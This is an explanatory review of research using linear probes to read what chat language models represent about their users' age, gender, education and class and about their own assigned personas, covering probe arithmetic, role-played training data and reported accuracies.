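# Linear probes for what a language model represents about its user and about itself

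## What is a linear probe, and what could it show about a user or about the model itself?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity reveals some property of the input. They run texts through the network without changing its weights, record the numbers it computes, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers to a label, such as a word's part of speech or the writer's age. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the approach to about 2015, when two groups probed word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers, one per word) for grammatical and semantic properties.

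With the arrival of chatbots, researchers could also use linear probes to test whether a model's internal activations carry information about the user (age, gender, schooling, intentions) and about the speaker the model is writing as.

### Where the numbers come from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The vectors it computes along the way are its *activations*.

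The usual description of how layers pass information along comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each token position has a single vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, and the MLP layers between them transform each position separately. If x is the stream before a layer and f(x) is what the layer computes, the stream afterwards is x + f(x). Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, information from an early layer can remain available to all later ones. Attention in these models uses only the current and earlier positions, so the vector at any position can hold information about everything up to that point but not about anything after it.

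Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* explains that a chat model continues a conversation made of messages, each with a role. The common roles are *user* for the person's messages, *assistant* for the model's, and *system* for directions on how the model should act, which usually come first. A *chat template* turns these messages into one long row of tokens, including special tokens that mark who is speaking. These special tokens differ from model to model, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

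The architecture has no separate slots for facts about the user and facts about the assistant. Both share the same residual stream, and only the markers and the surrounding text distinguish them.

### From weights to a probability

The standard probe is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number called the bias. The product w·x is the sum of the entries of x, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, σ, converts the total, w·x + b, into a probability between 0 and 1.

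Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, and one conversation gave x = (2, −1, 0.5). A probe for "this user went to college" has weights w = (0.9, −0.4, 0.6) and bias b = −0.5. The weighted sum plus the bias is 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 2.0, and σ(2.0) is about 0.88. The probe therefore estimates an 88% chance that the user went to college.

When there are more than two categories, researchers often use *one-versus-rest* training, in which they train one probe per category to distinguish it from all the others. In the toy example, a second probe, for "high school", might return 0.35 on the same vector, and a third, for "some schooling", might return 0.12. The prediction is the category with the highest number. The three numbers don't sum to 1 because each probe calculates its number independently of the others.

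Training searches for the weights that make the training labels most probable. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. In the toy case, that is 0.13 if the user went to college and 2.13 if not. *Regularisation* adds a second penalty for large weights, which discourages the probe from relying heavily on a quirk of a few examples. The usual form, L2, is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a constant that the researcher picks.

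Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used this recipe on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model whose residual stream has 5,120 numbers at each position. They omitted the bias term, trained one-versus-rest with L2 regularisation, fitted separate probes at every layer, and kept back 20% of the conversations for testing. This *held-out split* matters a great deal here because the gender probes had 5,120 weights each but only 1,920 training conversations, out of 2,400 in total. When weights outnumber examples, some choice of weights will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training set is therefore almost no evidence that a probe has found a real pattern. High accuracy on the held-out conversations is better evidence, though only for conversations of the same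 kind.

Researchers restrict the probe to a weighted sum, even though a more flexible classifier would often score higher, mainly because a flexible classifier can learn the task by itself, and the researcher then learns nothing about the model. Belinkov describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019, in which researchers give every word type a random label, train the probe on those labels, and subtract the resulting score from the probe's score on the real task. Linear probes tended to do well on this check and non-linear ones badly. The check suits properties of single words, but a user's age is a property of a whole conversation, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend the idea even to sentences.

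The researcher also has to choose which token to probe, and Chen and colleagues tried two. Their *reading probes* use the activations at the last token of a sentence that they appended in the chatbot's voice, "I think the [attribute] of this user is". That sentence prompts the model for the attribute, so a reading probe may pick up an inference that the model would not otherwise have made. Their *control probes* use the last token of the user's final message, with nothing added, so they measure what the activations contain when the model is about to answer an ordinary request. Chen and colleagues then used the control probes' weights for *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs to see whether its output changes.

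### The user model and the system model

The motivation for looking for a model of the user comes from an essay on interface design, *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023). It describes an exchange with ChatGPT in Portuguese, where a speaker usually has to pick a grammatical gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used masculine forms with one user, even when she asked for help choosing clothes for a formal event, but switched to feminine forms after she mentioned that she was thinking of wearing a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that the network represents the user, including a gender feature, and that this feature had flipped. They called the network's model of the person it is talking to the *User Model*.

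The *System Model* is the network's model of itself, the counterpart to its model of the user. "The System Model and the User Model" illustrates it with a widely reported chat in which Microsoft's Bing told a user "You have not been a good user" and said it had been "a good Bing". The paper deliberately defines the System Model loosely, to include any internal feature tied to the system's large-scale behaviour, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact, or what it is trying to communicate. The paper avoids the term "self-model" because of its overtones of consciousness.

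Viégas and Wattenberg wanted to show the system's model of the user and its model of itself on a display beside the chat, like the gauges in a car. A 53-year-old in London asking for advice would want to know if the system was answering as though to a teenager in Cleveland, especially if the advice was serious. A dial showing that the system was producing fiction would help the user judge how far to trust an answer, and a feature related to deception would be an obvious choice for a warning light. They also expected these internal models to be unstable, which they saw as another reason to display them. If the system switches between treating the user as an adult and as a child, the user should tell it which is right.

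Viégas and Wattenberg offered all this as conjecture. They said they had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system, and that the switch of gender by itself proves little, because a purely statistical text predictor with a long enough memory would do the same. Two years later, after the work on LLaMa2Chat, their *Dashboards for AI* (2025) repeated the proposal with more confidence about gender. It said that ChatGPT "appears to have" a model of gender in any language, where the first essay had only speculated that it did. The added confidence concerns the user model, while for the system model they still mostly gave reasons why finding it would be useful.

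### Four targets in one conversation

"What the model represents about the user" and "what it represents about itself" each cover two things to measure. One example for the user is age, for which Chen and colleagues used four brackets: child (under 13), adolescent (13 to 17), adult (18 to 64) and older adult (over 64).

A system message tells a model to play Rosa, a 40-year-old maths tutor. The user, a 70-year-old man who has gone back to evening classes, types that his teacher wants the fractions worksheet tomorrow and that he is stuck on question three. Asked in a multiple-choice question how old this user is, the model picks "child". Its reply as Rosa is full of slang and complaints about homework, and anyone who saw only that reply would guess that its writer was about 15.

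| Target | Value here | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's true attribute | Older adult | Facts about the man himself |
| The model's belief about the user | Child | The model's own answers or behaviour |
| The assigned persona | Adult | The system message |
| The attribute shown in the output | Adolescent | A judge who reads only the reply |

A researcher could train a probe for any of these on the same activation vectors. What the probe learns depends on where the labels came from, whatever the paper's title calls it. In most conversations the four values don't differ like this, because users tend to sound their age and models mostly play the role they are given. A probe trained on one value will then also score well on a closely related one, and only cases where the two differ can show which one it tracks.

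The model's belief about the user needs the most care because, as Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, it has no external ground truth. To measure it, they ask the model multiple-choice questions after a conversation, read off the probability it gives to each option letter, and average over different orders of the options. If this method shows that the model believes the man of 70 is a child, a probe that returns "child" is correct about the model's belief, which is what matters for a dashboard, even though the belief is false. However, the model's answer to a direct question may not match whatever shapes its ordinary replies.

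The persona and the output both concern *self-attributes*, properties of the speaker the model is producing. Removing the system message doesn't remove that speaker. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the view that the helpful assistant is one of many personas a model learns from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines it. The paper cites work that found a dominant direction in the activations that tracks how strongly a model is in that default role. On this view, "the model itself" is not a fifth target separate from the others, or at least a probe result would need further argument to show that it is.

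### Decodable, computed, used

A good held-out score shows that an attribute is *decodable*, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations predicts it. The model still may not have inferred the attribute, and the attribute may not affect its output.

An activation vector is computed from the input text, so it cannot carry more information about the user than the text does. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) starts from this fact to compare probes with classifiers that see only the text. If a user writes "my husband", the vector for "husband" enters the residual stream before the first layer, and a probe may need little more than that vector.

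*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests whether a probe's success reflects what a model has learned. It is named after a dead fish in whose brain scan a standard analysis once found responses to photographs of people. In one test, probes were trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model, and of 100 copies of BERT whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. Every layer of the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random copies. In a second test, on the latitude and longitude of place names, the raw word vectors of a small model already explained about 45% of the variation. The trained layers improved on this and were clearly ahead of random ones by the end of the network, so comparison with random networks does not rule out every finding.

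In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) ask whether a language model's representation of user attributes is "a world model or a word model". Their probe for socioeconomic status classified a user who owned a Rolls-Royce as wealthy. To test whether it was responding to the person or the brand name, they compared "I have a Rolls-Royce" with a sentence in which George says that his friend has one, and tried car brands from Kia upwards. They took the results as evidence of a user model. The comparison is a good check on whether the probe responds to single words, but a weaker check on whether it responds to wording in general, since a text classifier that detects "I have" could also separate the two sentences.

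A probe takes no part in producing the model's output, so finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *formation*, the path from input to activation, from *use*, the path from activation to output. Probes provide evidence only about formation. To get evidence of use, researchers have to remove or change the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

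Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared what a probe can read with what a model uses. They trained tiny models to close nested brackets in the correct order, a task where the right answer is known exactly. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth in the harder versions of the task), yet erasing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one. Further tests suggested that the attention mechanism does draw on the erased geometry, so "unused" is a little too strong. These models have only two layers, but a similar gap appears in Qwen3 14B, a model of 14 billion parameters.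 *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that probes on this model often recover category relations reasonably well, while the directions they find only weakly control the words it predicts. In two smaller Llama models, reading and control went together.

A probe can also fail to find information that the model does represent. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The model represented each piece by whose it was rather than by its color. A chatbot may likewise represent its users in categories other than "social class" or "education".

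Changing the first entry of x from 2 to 0 lowers the toy probe's probability that the user has a college education from 0.88 to 0.55. This drop follows from the probe's arithmetic and would happen with any network. The change will make the chatbot explain things more simply only if its later layers also use that direction. To find out, researchers have to make the change while the model runs and look at what it writes.

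## How does role-play produce labelled conversations for training probes?

To train a probe for a user's age, researchers need many conversations with users whose age they know, but the large public collections of real chats don't record age. WildChat, used in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), has a million conversations with ChatGPT, along with locations, request headers (technical details sent by the browser) and scrambled IP addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M is similar in size but has little metadata. The text also has gaps. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports name placeholders in the users' messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and privacy-redaction tags in WildChat.

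A few research teams have instead recruited people, asked them about themselves and recorded their chats. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two such datasets in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. PRISM has 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 in English from 1,220 people in India and the United States. In about 60% of the PRISM conversations, the organisers had asked participants to discuss their values or something controversial, and about three quarters of the Community Alignment conversations opened with a message that the organisers had written. A probe can't learn much about the sender from a prewritten request for good cafés in Pondicherry. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a smaller dataset, in which 770 participants filled in a demographic form and had four conversations each. The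 researchers assigned each participant a topic and a model.

Chen and colleagues, working in 2024, found no chat dataset with the labels they needed. They had language models make up the users.

### One instruction, one conversation

In a role-play pipeline, a researcher picks an attribute, tells a language model to write a conversation with a speaker who has it, and uses the instruction as the label. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat-13B, the model they were going to probe. A single model wrote both sides of each conversation and began every turn with a marker showing who was speaking.

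The main instruction for gender is to write a conversation between a human user and an AI assistant in which the user is, for example, male. It includes the line "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender" and a request to be creative about the topics. The rest concerns formatting. With "male" filled in, the result might be a user who wants ideas for his wife's birthday and then asks how to trim his beard for the dinner. The instruction doesn't mention a wife or a beard, but the model has to make the user recognisable as a man through text, so it adds details like these.

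This wording produced 72% of the gender conversations. For the other 28%, Chen and colleagues added that gender might show in how users address themselves or their partner. The instructions for the other attributes vary in how openly they invite the model to give the answer away:

- For age, the topic or the user's way of talking should reflect the age, and the user may or may not mention it. Half of the instructions add that an age, if mentioned, should be an exact number.
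- For education, about a third of the instructions suggest that the user may talk about a diploma or degree.
- For socioeconomic status, half of the instructions ask the model to show that the user belongs to one class and *not* to the other two. This is a request to sharpen the boundary between classes, which in real life is blurred.

LLaMa2Chat also received a system message telling it to keep its responses "socially unbiased and positive in nature", so it had to convey a user's gender while avoiding bias. This may have weakened the gender cues in the conversations it generated, and Garg did find gender harder to predict from their wording than from that of GPT-3.5's conversations.

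The result was 13,900 conversations with an average of 7.5 turns, in four separate sets:

| Attribute | Classes | Conversations | GPT-4 agreed with the label | Topics | Users showing a further attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 4,000 | 88% | 171 | 0.0% |
| Gender | Male, female | 2,400 | 93% | 101 | 0.5% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 4,500 | Not scored | 158 | 0.7% |
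| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 95% | 109 | 1.3% |

Each label has between 1,000 and 1,500 conversations. Because each attribute has its own set, a conversation written for age has no assigned gender or socioeconomic class, and the generating model filled those in without instruction. The released files don't match the table exactly. Garg counts at least 2,900 conversations for every attribute, and none by LLaMa2Chat for education.

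### What GPT-4 could and couldn't check

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 read all of this because reading it by hand would have taken too long and they worried about human bias. The last three columns of the table show GPT-4's judgments.

Most of the disagreements about age were between neighbouring classes. Disagreements between child and adolescent occurred in 6.9% of the age conversations, and disagreements between adult and older adult in another 3.9%. The conversations with disagreements seem to have stayed in the data with their original labels, since the held-out set for age has 800 conversations, exactly a fifth of the full 4,000.

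Agreement of 93% or 95% suggests that the labels are reliable, but it also means that another model can almost always identify the attribute from the text. Such data are useful for finding the direction for "female" in the activations, but much less useful for testing whether a model infers anything that isn't obvious.

Education has no agreement score because GPT-4 couldn't determine a user's level unless the user stated it, and it also confused middle school with high school. The labels in the largest of the four sets are therefore unchecked. Garg's text-only classifier, which was trained on labelled examples of the same conversations, didn't have this problem, though. GPT-4 may have been cautious, or GPT-3.5 may write "a user with some schooling" in regular patterns that a classifier can learn from examples but that a reader wouldn't accept as evidence of anyone's schooling.

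The topic counts measure variety, but not whether the classes share topics. If every man asked about cars and every woman about skincare, there could still be 101 topics. The last column is meant to detect hidden correlations, such as men appearing too often in conversations about luxury cars, which would link gender to wealth. Its figures look too low to take literally. Being plainly nine years old implies not having been to college, yet GPT-4 found no further attributes anywhere in the age set. It presumably counted only attributes that users displayed outright.

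Chen and colleagues initially included a third gender class, non-binary, but dropped it. Both the generated conversations and the probes trained on them had problems, particularly a confusion of non-binary identity with sexual orientation, and Chen and colleagues judged what the probes picked up to be potentially inaccurate and offensive. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) later found a related problem when models describe themselves in an assigned persona. Non-binary personas talk about their gender identity far more than other personas do. Chen and colleagues note that their system can still represent "neither male nor female", since the probes for the two remaining classes can both return a low number. However, the probes aren't trained to do this, because no training conversation has a user for whom both numbers should be low.

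### Other ways to give a made-up user a label

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that the attributes in Chen and colleagues' data show up mostly through the generating model's stereotypes. If a probe returns "female" for a user who asks about dresses, nobody can tell whether the model represents something about this user or only associates dresses with women. They instead write the user's side from templates, so that they control exactly what the user reveals.

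Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández train their probes only on short introductions. A user writes "Hi, I'm a 16-year-old" or just "Hi", which is labelled "no information", a class that Chen and colleagues' data lack. Each attribute has between 442 and 1,282 introductions. Six rounds of requests follow the introduction, each with a slot for an item, such as "I want to get some {}, where should I go?" The item may be neutral, like water, or stereotyped, like beer for men. The researchers collected 404 stereotyped items, most of them from 141 social science articles and the rest from an existing test of social bias.

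This method produced 14,000 conversations, and in more than half of them the introduction clashes with the items. For instance, a user says he is a man and then asks about clothing design. The role-play pipeline would rarely produce that conversation, because a model told to reflect a man's gender would be unlikely to choose that topic. A probe for the user's stated gender and a probe for the model's stereotyped guess should give different results on such a conversation.

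In *open self-disclosure*, the user also states the attribute, but gives several at once and mentions other people. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, wrote 2,500 prompts in which users give their gender, race and class. In one, a woman says that she is White and poor and that her neighbour is rich. Including the neighbour prevents a probe from succeeding just by detecting the word "rich". They spread the prompts evenly over all combinations of attributes so that gender doesn't predict class. They also translated a quarter of the prompts into ten languages. Another 500 prompts disclose nothing and come from collections of factual questions and Python exercises.

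In one of their harder test prompts, a user who is six months pregnant describes a poor Black man who gave up his seat at a bus stop. The probe must predict the user's gender from the pregnancy, not from the details about the man. The labels are as certain as labels for invented people can be, since the text states or implies them. But hardly anyone opens a chat by listing their race, sex and income, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti leave open whether their findings apply to real users.

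The last design leaves the attribute unstated and puts *a stereotyped cue before a task*. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and then asks for the infobox of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. Infoboxes have a field for gender, so the model has to choose one without being asked directly about the user's gender, which chat models often decline to answer. The user has no true gender, so what the model writes shows its belief about the user.

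Cues can also be subtler than weightlifting. *It's How You Ask* (2026) uses 1,034 prompts in two versions each, one phrased in a way associated with women and one in a way associated with men, and adds men's or women's names as sign-offs. Both versions make the same request, so a probe can't infer the label from the topic. But the label describes the phrasing rather than the user, since plenty of men write in the style associated with women. When the user in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study mentions a job, they compare the probe's output with the share of women in that job in US labour statistics, so a user who works as a nanny has a high probability of being a woman rather than a gender label.

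### The same pipeline for the model's own side

To get labelled data for self-attributes, researchers assign the model a persona in a system message, have it answer questions in that role and record its activations. The label can come from the system message or from a judge who reads the answers.

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) take the labels from the system message. They wrote 30 personas by hand, each with a system prompt and a short backstory. The personas vary in formality and expertise, with two levels each, and in emotion and subject area, with five options each. They ran every persona four times on each of five topics (a casual hobby, technical instruction, emotional support, financial advice and informal troubleshooting), which produced 600 conversations of 15 assistant turns each. They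 repeated this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

The label is the assigned persona, one of 30, regardless of what the model writes. Sun and colleagues record the activations at the last token before each answer. At the first turn, the model has not yet written anything in character, and the system message is the only trace of the persona in its input, so a probe that identifies the persona could simply be detecting that message. From the second turn on, the input also includes the model's earlier answers, but it still contains the system message.

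Chen and colleagues' data don't have this problem. They gave the instruction to the model that wrote the conversation, then probed LLaMa2Chat on only the finished text. To do the same on the assistant's side, a researcher would have to delete the system message after the answers were written and run the model again on the remaining text.

Sun and colleagues split their data by conversation, so no conversation appears in both training and test data. But every persona appears in both, with the same system prompt, so the probes are never tested on a familiar persona whose prompt has been reworded. They were aware that a probe might rely on surface tone and marked groups of personas to allow a later check, but their main results don't use the groups.

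*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to label how fully each role-played answer stays in role. Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and had another model write five system prompts for each. The model playing the role then answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. GPT-4.1-mini labelled each answer as fully in role with no mention of being an AI, partly in role but still identifying as an AI, or not in role at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the last kind and kept the first two separate, so "fully robot" and "somewhat robot" became different entries. They also collected 1,200 answers from the model as its ordinary self, most of them under system prompts such as "Respond as yourself".

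They then averaged the activations over the tokens of the answers, after the model had started to speak in character. They wanted one average vector per role and didn't train a classifier, though the same data could train one. Each of the 275 roles had two possible entries, one for fully played answers and one for partly played answers, and an entry needed at least ten usable answers. Of the 550 possible entries, between 377 and 463 survived, depending on the model. Many instructions to play a role evidently didn't produce the requested performance, and a pipeline that used the instruction as the label would have counted those answers anyway.

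*Persona Matters* (2026) applies a similar filter to character traits. It pairs a system prompt that encourages a trait with one that encourages its opposite, and keeps an answer only if a judge scores it at least 50 out of 100 on both the trait and coherence.

A filter of this kind makes the labels fit the output better, but it removes the answers in which the displayed persona differs from the assigned one. Without those answers, researchers cannot tell which of the two a probe tracks. Sun and colleagues' unfiltered data may well contain such answers, but they are not marked as such.

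### What a model puts into its characters

Language models exaggerate how much people's social group determines what they think, even when nobody asks them to emphasise it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real survey answers with those of models playing respondents. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real respondents, but 60 to 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the word associations models produce for different social groups are also easier to tell apart than those people produce.

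Chen and colleagues' instructions add to this tendency by explicitly asking for the attribute to show. Their data should contain very few ordinary chatbot users, such as a woman who asks for help with a spreadsheet in messages that anyone could have written. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández took their stereotypes from published research rather than from a model, but a user who mentions a stereotype in each of six rounds is no more typical than the users in Chen and colleagues' data.

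Role-played conversations also carry the style of the model that generates them. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found words like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of human users' turns. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes simulated users as uniformly polite and too wordy, and as giving more specific information than real customers do. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) likewise describes their messages as longer and more formal, although *Lost in Simulation* found about the same number of words per turn. These comparisons mostly involve newer models that play a user turn by turn, often a customer with a task, so they are only indirect evidence about GPT-3.5 writing a whole chat by itself.

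Politeness that all simulated users share can't help a probe tell them apart, though it means the probe isn't trained on curt users. A style that varies with the label is a bigger problem. If GPT-3.5 always writes children the same way, the probe may learn to detect that style and learn little about children. Garg's comparison of the two generating models suggests that this happens to some extent, since a text classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations did worse on LLaMa2Chat's. The conversations LLaMa2Chat generated are also a problem because they reflect how that model portrays a poor user, and the probe is then used to detect "poor user" in the same model's activations.

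Topics are easier to control. Every persona in Sun and colleagues' data covers the same five topics, so the topic alone can't identify the persona. In Chen and colleagues' data, the generating model was given the label when it chose the topic, so the two can be correlated. Removing this correlation completely would also be unrealistic, because real people's topics vary with who they are. In the PRISM and Community Alignment chats, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues found that topics are a partial proxy for demographic groups and predict a model's advice better than the demographics do.

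The labels have no such remedy. An instruction determines which persona a model was assigned, but a user label is supposed to record a fact about a real person, and these conversations have no real user. When GPT-4 classified one of the simulated "children" as an adolescent, there was no birth date to check whether the label or GPT-4 was right.

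## How accurately do probes read a user's attributes from role-played chats?

Probes correctly predict the assigned label more than 90% of the time on new conversations of the kind they were trained on. Chen and colleagues reported the accuracies below in 2024 for LLaMa2Chat-13B, measured at the best layer on the held-out 20% of conversations.

| Attribute | Guessing | Reading probe | Control probe |
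|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% |

The reading probes, which use activations taken after a sentence asking for the attribute, score only two or three points higher than the control probes, so most of the information they find is already present before anything prompts the model for it. For gender, three points amount to about 14 of the 480 held-out conversations. All the scores are slightly too high because Chen and colleagues picked the best layer using the same conversations they scored the probes on.

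The reading probe for age matches the label 98% of the time, while GPT-4 matches the label 88% of the time. The probe was trained on 3,200 labelled examples, from which it could learn how the generating model portrays children and adolescents, and GPT-4 was given none. The gap therefore doesn't show that a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 estimated age better than GPT-4. A text-only classifier can learn the same patterns, and Garg found that it does almost as well as the probes.

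Later work on newer models has produced scores similar to those from 2024. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* trained age probes on Llama-3.2-3B with 600 of Chen and colleagues' conversations, and some reached 95%. Other researchers have tested models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, OLMo, Qwen3, Magistral and GPT-OSS families. All the models tested have open weights, which outsiders need to record activations, and the largest has 24 billion parameters.

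### From stated identity to names, jobs and tastes

In December 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes on chats where users state their gender, race and class, then applied them to chats where users only hint at these attributes. They studied Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B, fitting one probe per attribute at each layer on last-token activations.

At the best layer, the probes had an AUC of 0.999 for Qwen3, 0.995 for Magistral, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for OLMo2, the smallest of the four. For gender, AUC is the chance that a probe for "female" gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman than to a randomly chosen man, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. These numbers aren't comparable with the accuracies from 2024, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. A probe that gave every woman 0.10 and every man 0.01 would have a perfect AUC, but with a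 cut-off of 0.5 it would classify everyone as a man.

Scores this high are unsurprising when the user has just written "I'm a woman", but they also stayed high when users implied their gender with phrases like "as a father" or mentioned other people with different attributes. They fell only slightly over five or more further turns.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then gave the same probes messages in which users mention only a name, a job or something they like:

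- **Names.** They used common first names for men and women, and common surnames for Black and White Americans, from US census records. For Magistral, the AUC was 0.989 for gender and 0.984 for race.
- **Jobs.** Across 50 occupations, they compared the gender probe's output with the actual share of women in each job. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the jobs in the same order, was 0.87 for Qwen3, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. The class probe followed hourly wages less closely, at 0.40, 0.70 and 0.43.
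- **Tastes and possessions.** An earlier survey had asked 398 Americans to place 59 items, such as sports and foods, on scales for gender, race and class. GPT-OSS's probes put 80% of pairs in the same order as the survey for gender and race, and 68% for class, where chance is 50%. On class they barely beat chance for clothes and music, and they ranked an SUV as richer than a limousine.

Role-played chats have no real users, so these tests can't show whether the probe reads users correctly, but they do provide evidence about the model's activations. The direction that separates "I'm a woman" from "I'm a man" also responds to "I work as a nanny", which contains neither "woman" nor "man". Shared vocabulary can't explain this, but a learned association between "nanny" and "woman" could. In a sample of OLMo2's public training text, the share of women among people doing each job correlated at 0.80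 with the probe's output.

Names are harder to read in other settings. In *It's How You Ask*, a probe on Llama-3.2-3B identified the gender of a sign-off name only 72% of the time, while a probe for the gendered style of the request reached 99%. Both probes used activations averaged over all the prompt's tokens. One name at the end changes that average very little, whereas the style involves hedges, tag questions and pronouns throughout the text. The 99% is also less impressive because GPT-4 had added or removed these features to vary the style.

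### When a user's interests contradict what they have said

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained one probe per attribute at each layer of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They added the same sentence as Chen and colleagues and included "no information" as a class. In cross-validation on the short introductions, accuracy reached 100% within the first half of the layers. The task is easy because each introduction either contains a phrase like "a 16-year-old" or doesn't.

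In the harder test, Neplenbroek and colleagues checked whether the probes still predicted the stated group after six rounds of neutral requests, such as ones about bread or watching films. They averaged the results over the last five layers.

| Stated attribute | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 87% | 99% | 67% |
| Gender | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Race | 100% | 91% | 75% |
| Socioeconomic status | 100% | 99% | 92% |

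The probes may score low on OLMo because the information faded from its activations, or because the activations changed in a way that these probes, trained only on introductions, can't read. For gender, the second explanation seems more likely, because after the same six rounds OLMo still gave the user's stated gender the highest probability as the next word in 90% of conversations.

When users didn't state their ethnicity but asked about stereotyped items, results differed sharply between models. Gemma's probe returned "Asian" in 7% of neutral conversations and 99% of those with stereotypically Asian items, like miso soup. Llama's went from 0% to 25%, and OLMo's stayed at 0%. With stereotypically Hispanic items, "Hispanic" rose from 0% to 89% for Gemma, 54% for Llama and 5% for OLMo. The probes' training data mentioned no food or hobbies, so they can't have learned these associations from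 their labels, as a probe trained on role-played conversations could.

In the last set of conversations, users said they belonged to one group, then asked about items stereotypically associated with another. When a user said he was a man but asked about stereotypically female items, Gemma's probe returned "male" in 56% of conversations, down from nearly 100% with neutral items, and "female" in 41%. For white users with stereotypically Asian interests, it returned "Asian" about twice as often as "white". Llama's probe was steadier on age and, mostly, on race, but it got users' gender wrong up to 39% of the time.

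Such readings are wrong about the user, who has stated his identity, but they may be right about what the model believes. Gemma's writing offers some support for this. When users made indirect requests, such as asking for a social media bio with their pronouns, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 20 percentage points more often than in neutral conversations. But when users asked directly what their gender was, Gemma never named the stereotyped one.

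Probes trained on stated attributes can be poor at predicting what the model itself believes about the user. Holmov and colleagues put explicit cues before 100 everyday tasks and trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on further examples with explicit cues, but only 0.39 to 0.43 when predicting the model's beliefs in natural chats. (Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and gives every class equal weight.) Probes trained directly on those beliefs scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same chats. The activations therefore contained the information, but the probes trained on explicit cues had learned the wrong directions for reading it.

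### How far one phrase moves the estimate

A researcher can find out which words change a probe's output by editing one feature of a message and leaving the rest alone. Tests of this kind on Llama-3.2-3B in 2026 started from 48 neutral messages on topics like travel, cooking and tech support, and produced 520 pairs. The probes followed Chen and colleagues' method, with an added probe for mood.

The gender probe defaulted strongly to male, giving a neutral question a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. "As a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "as a mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. Both phrases shifted the log-odds by about the same amount, so the 0.50 may reflect the probe's male default rather than uncertainty in the model about whether a mum is a woman.

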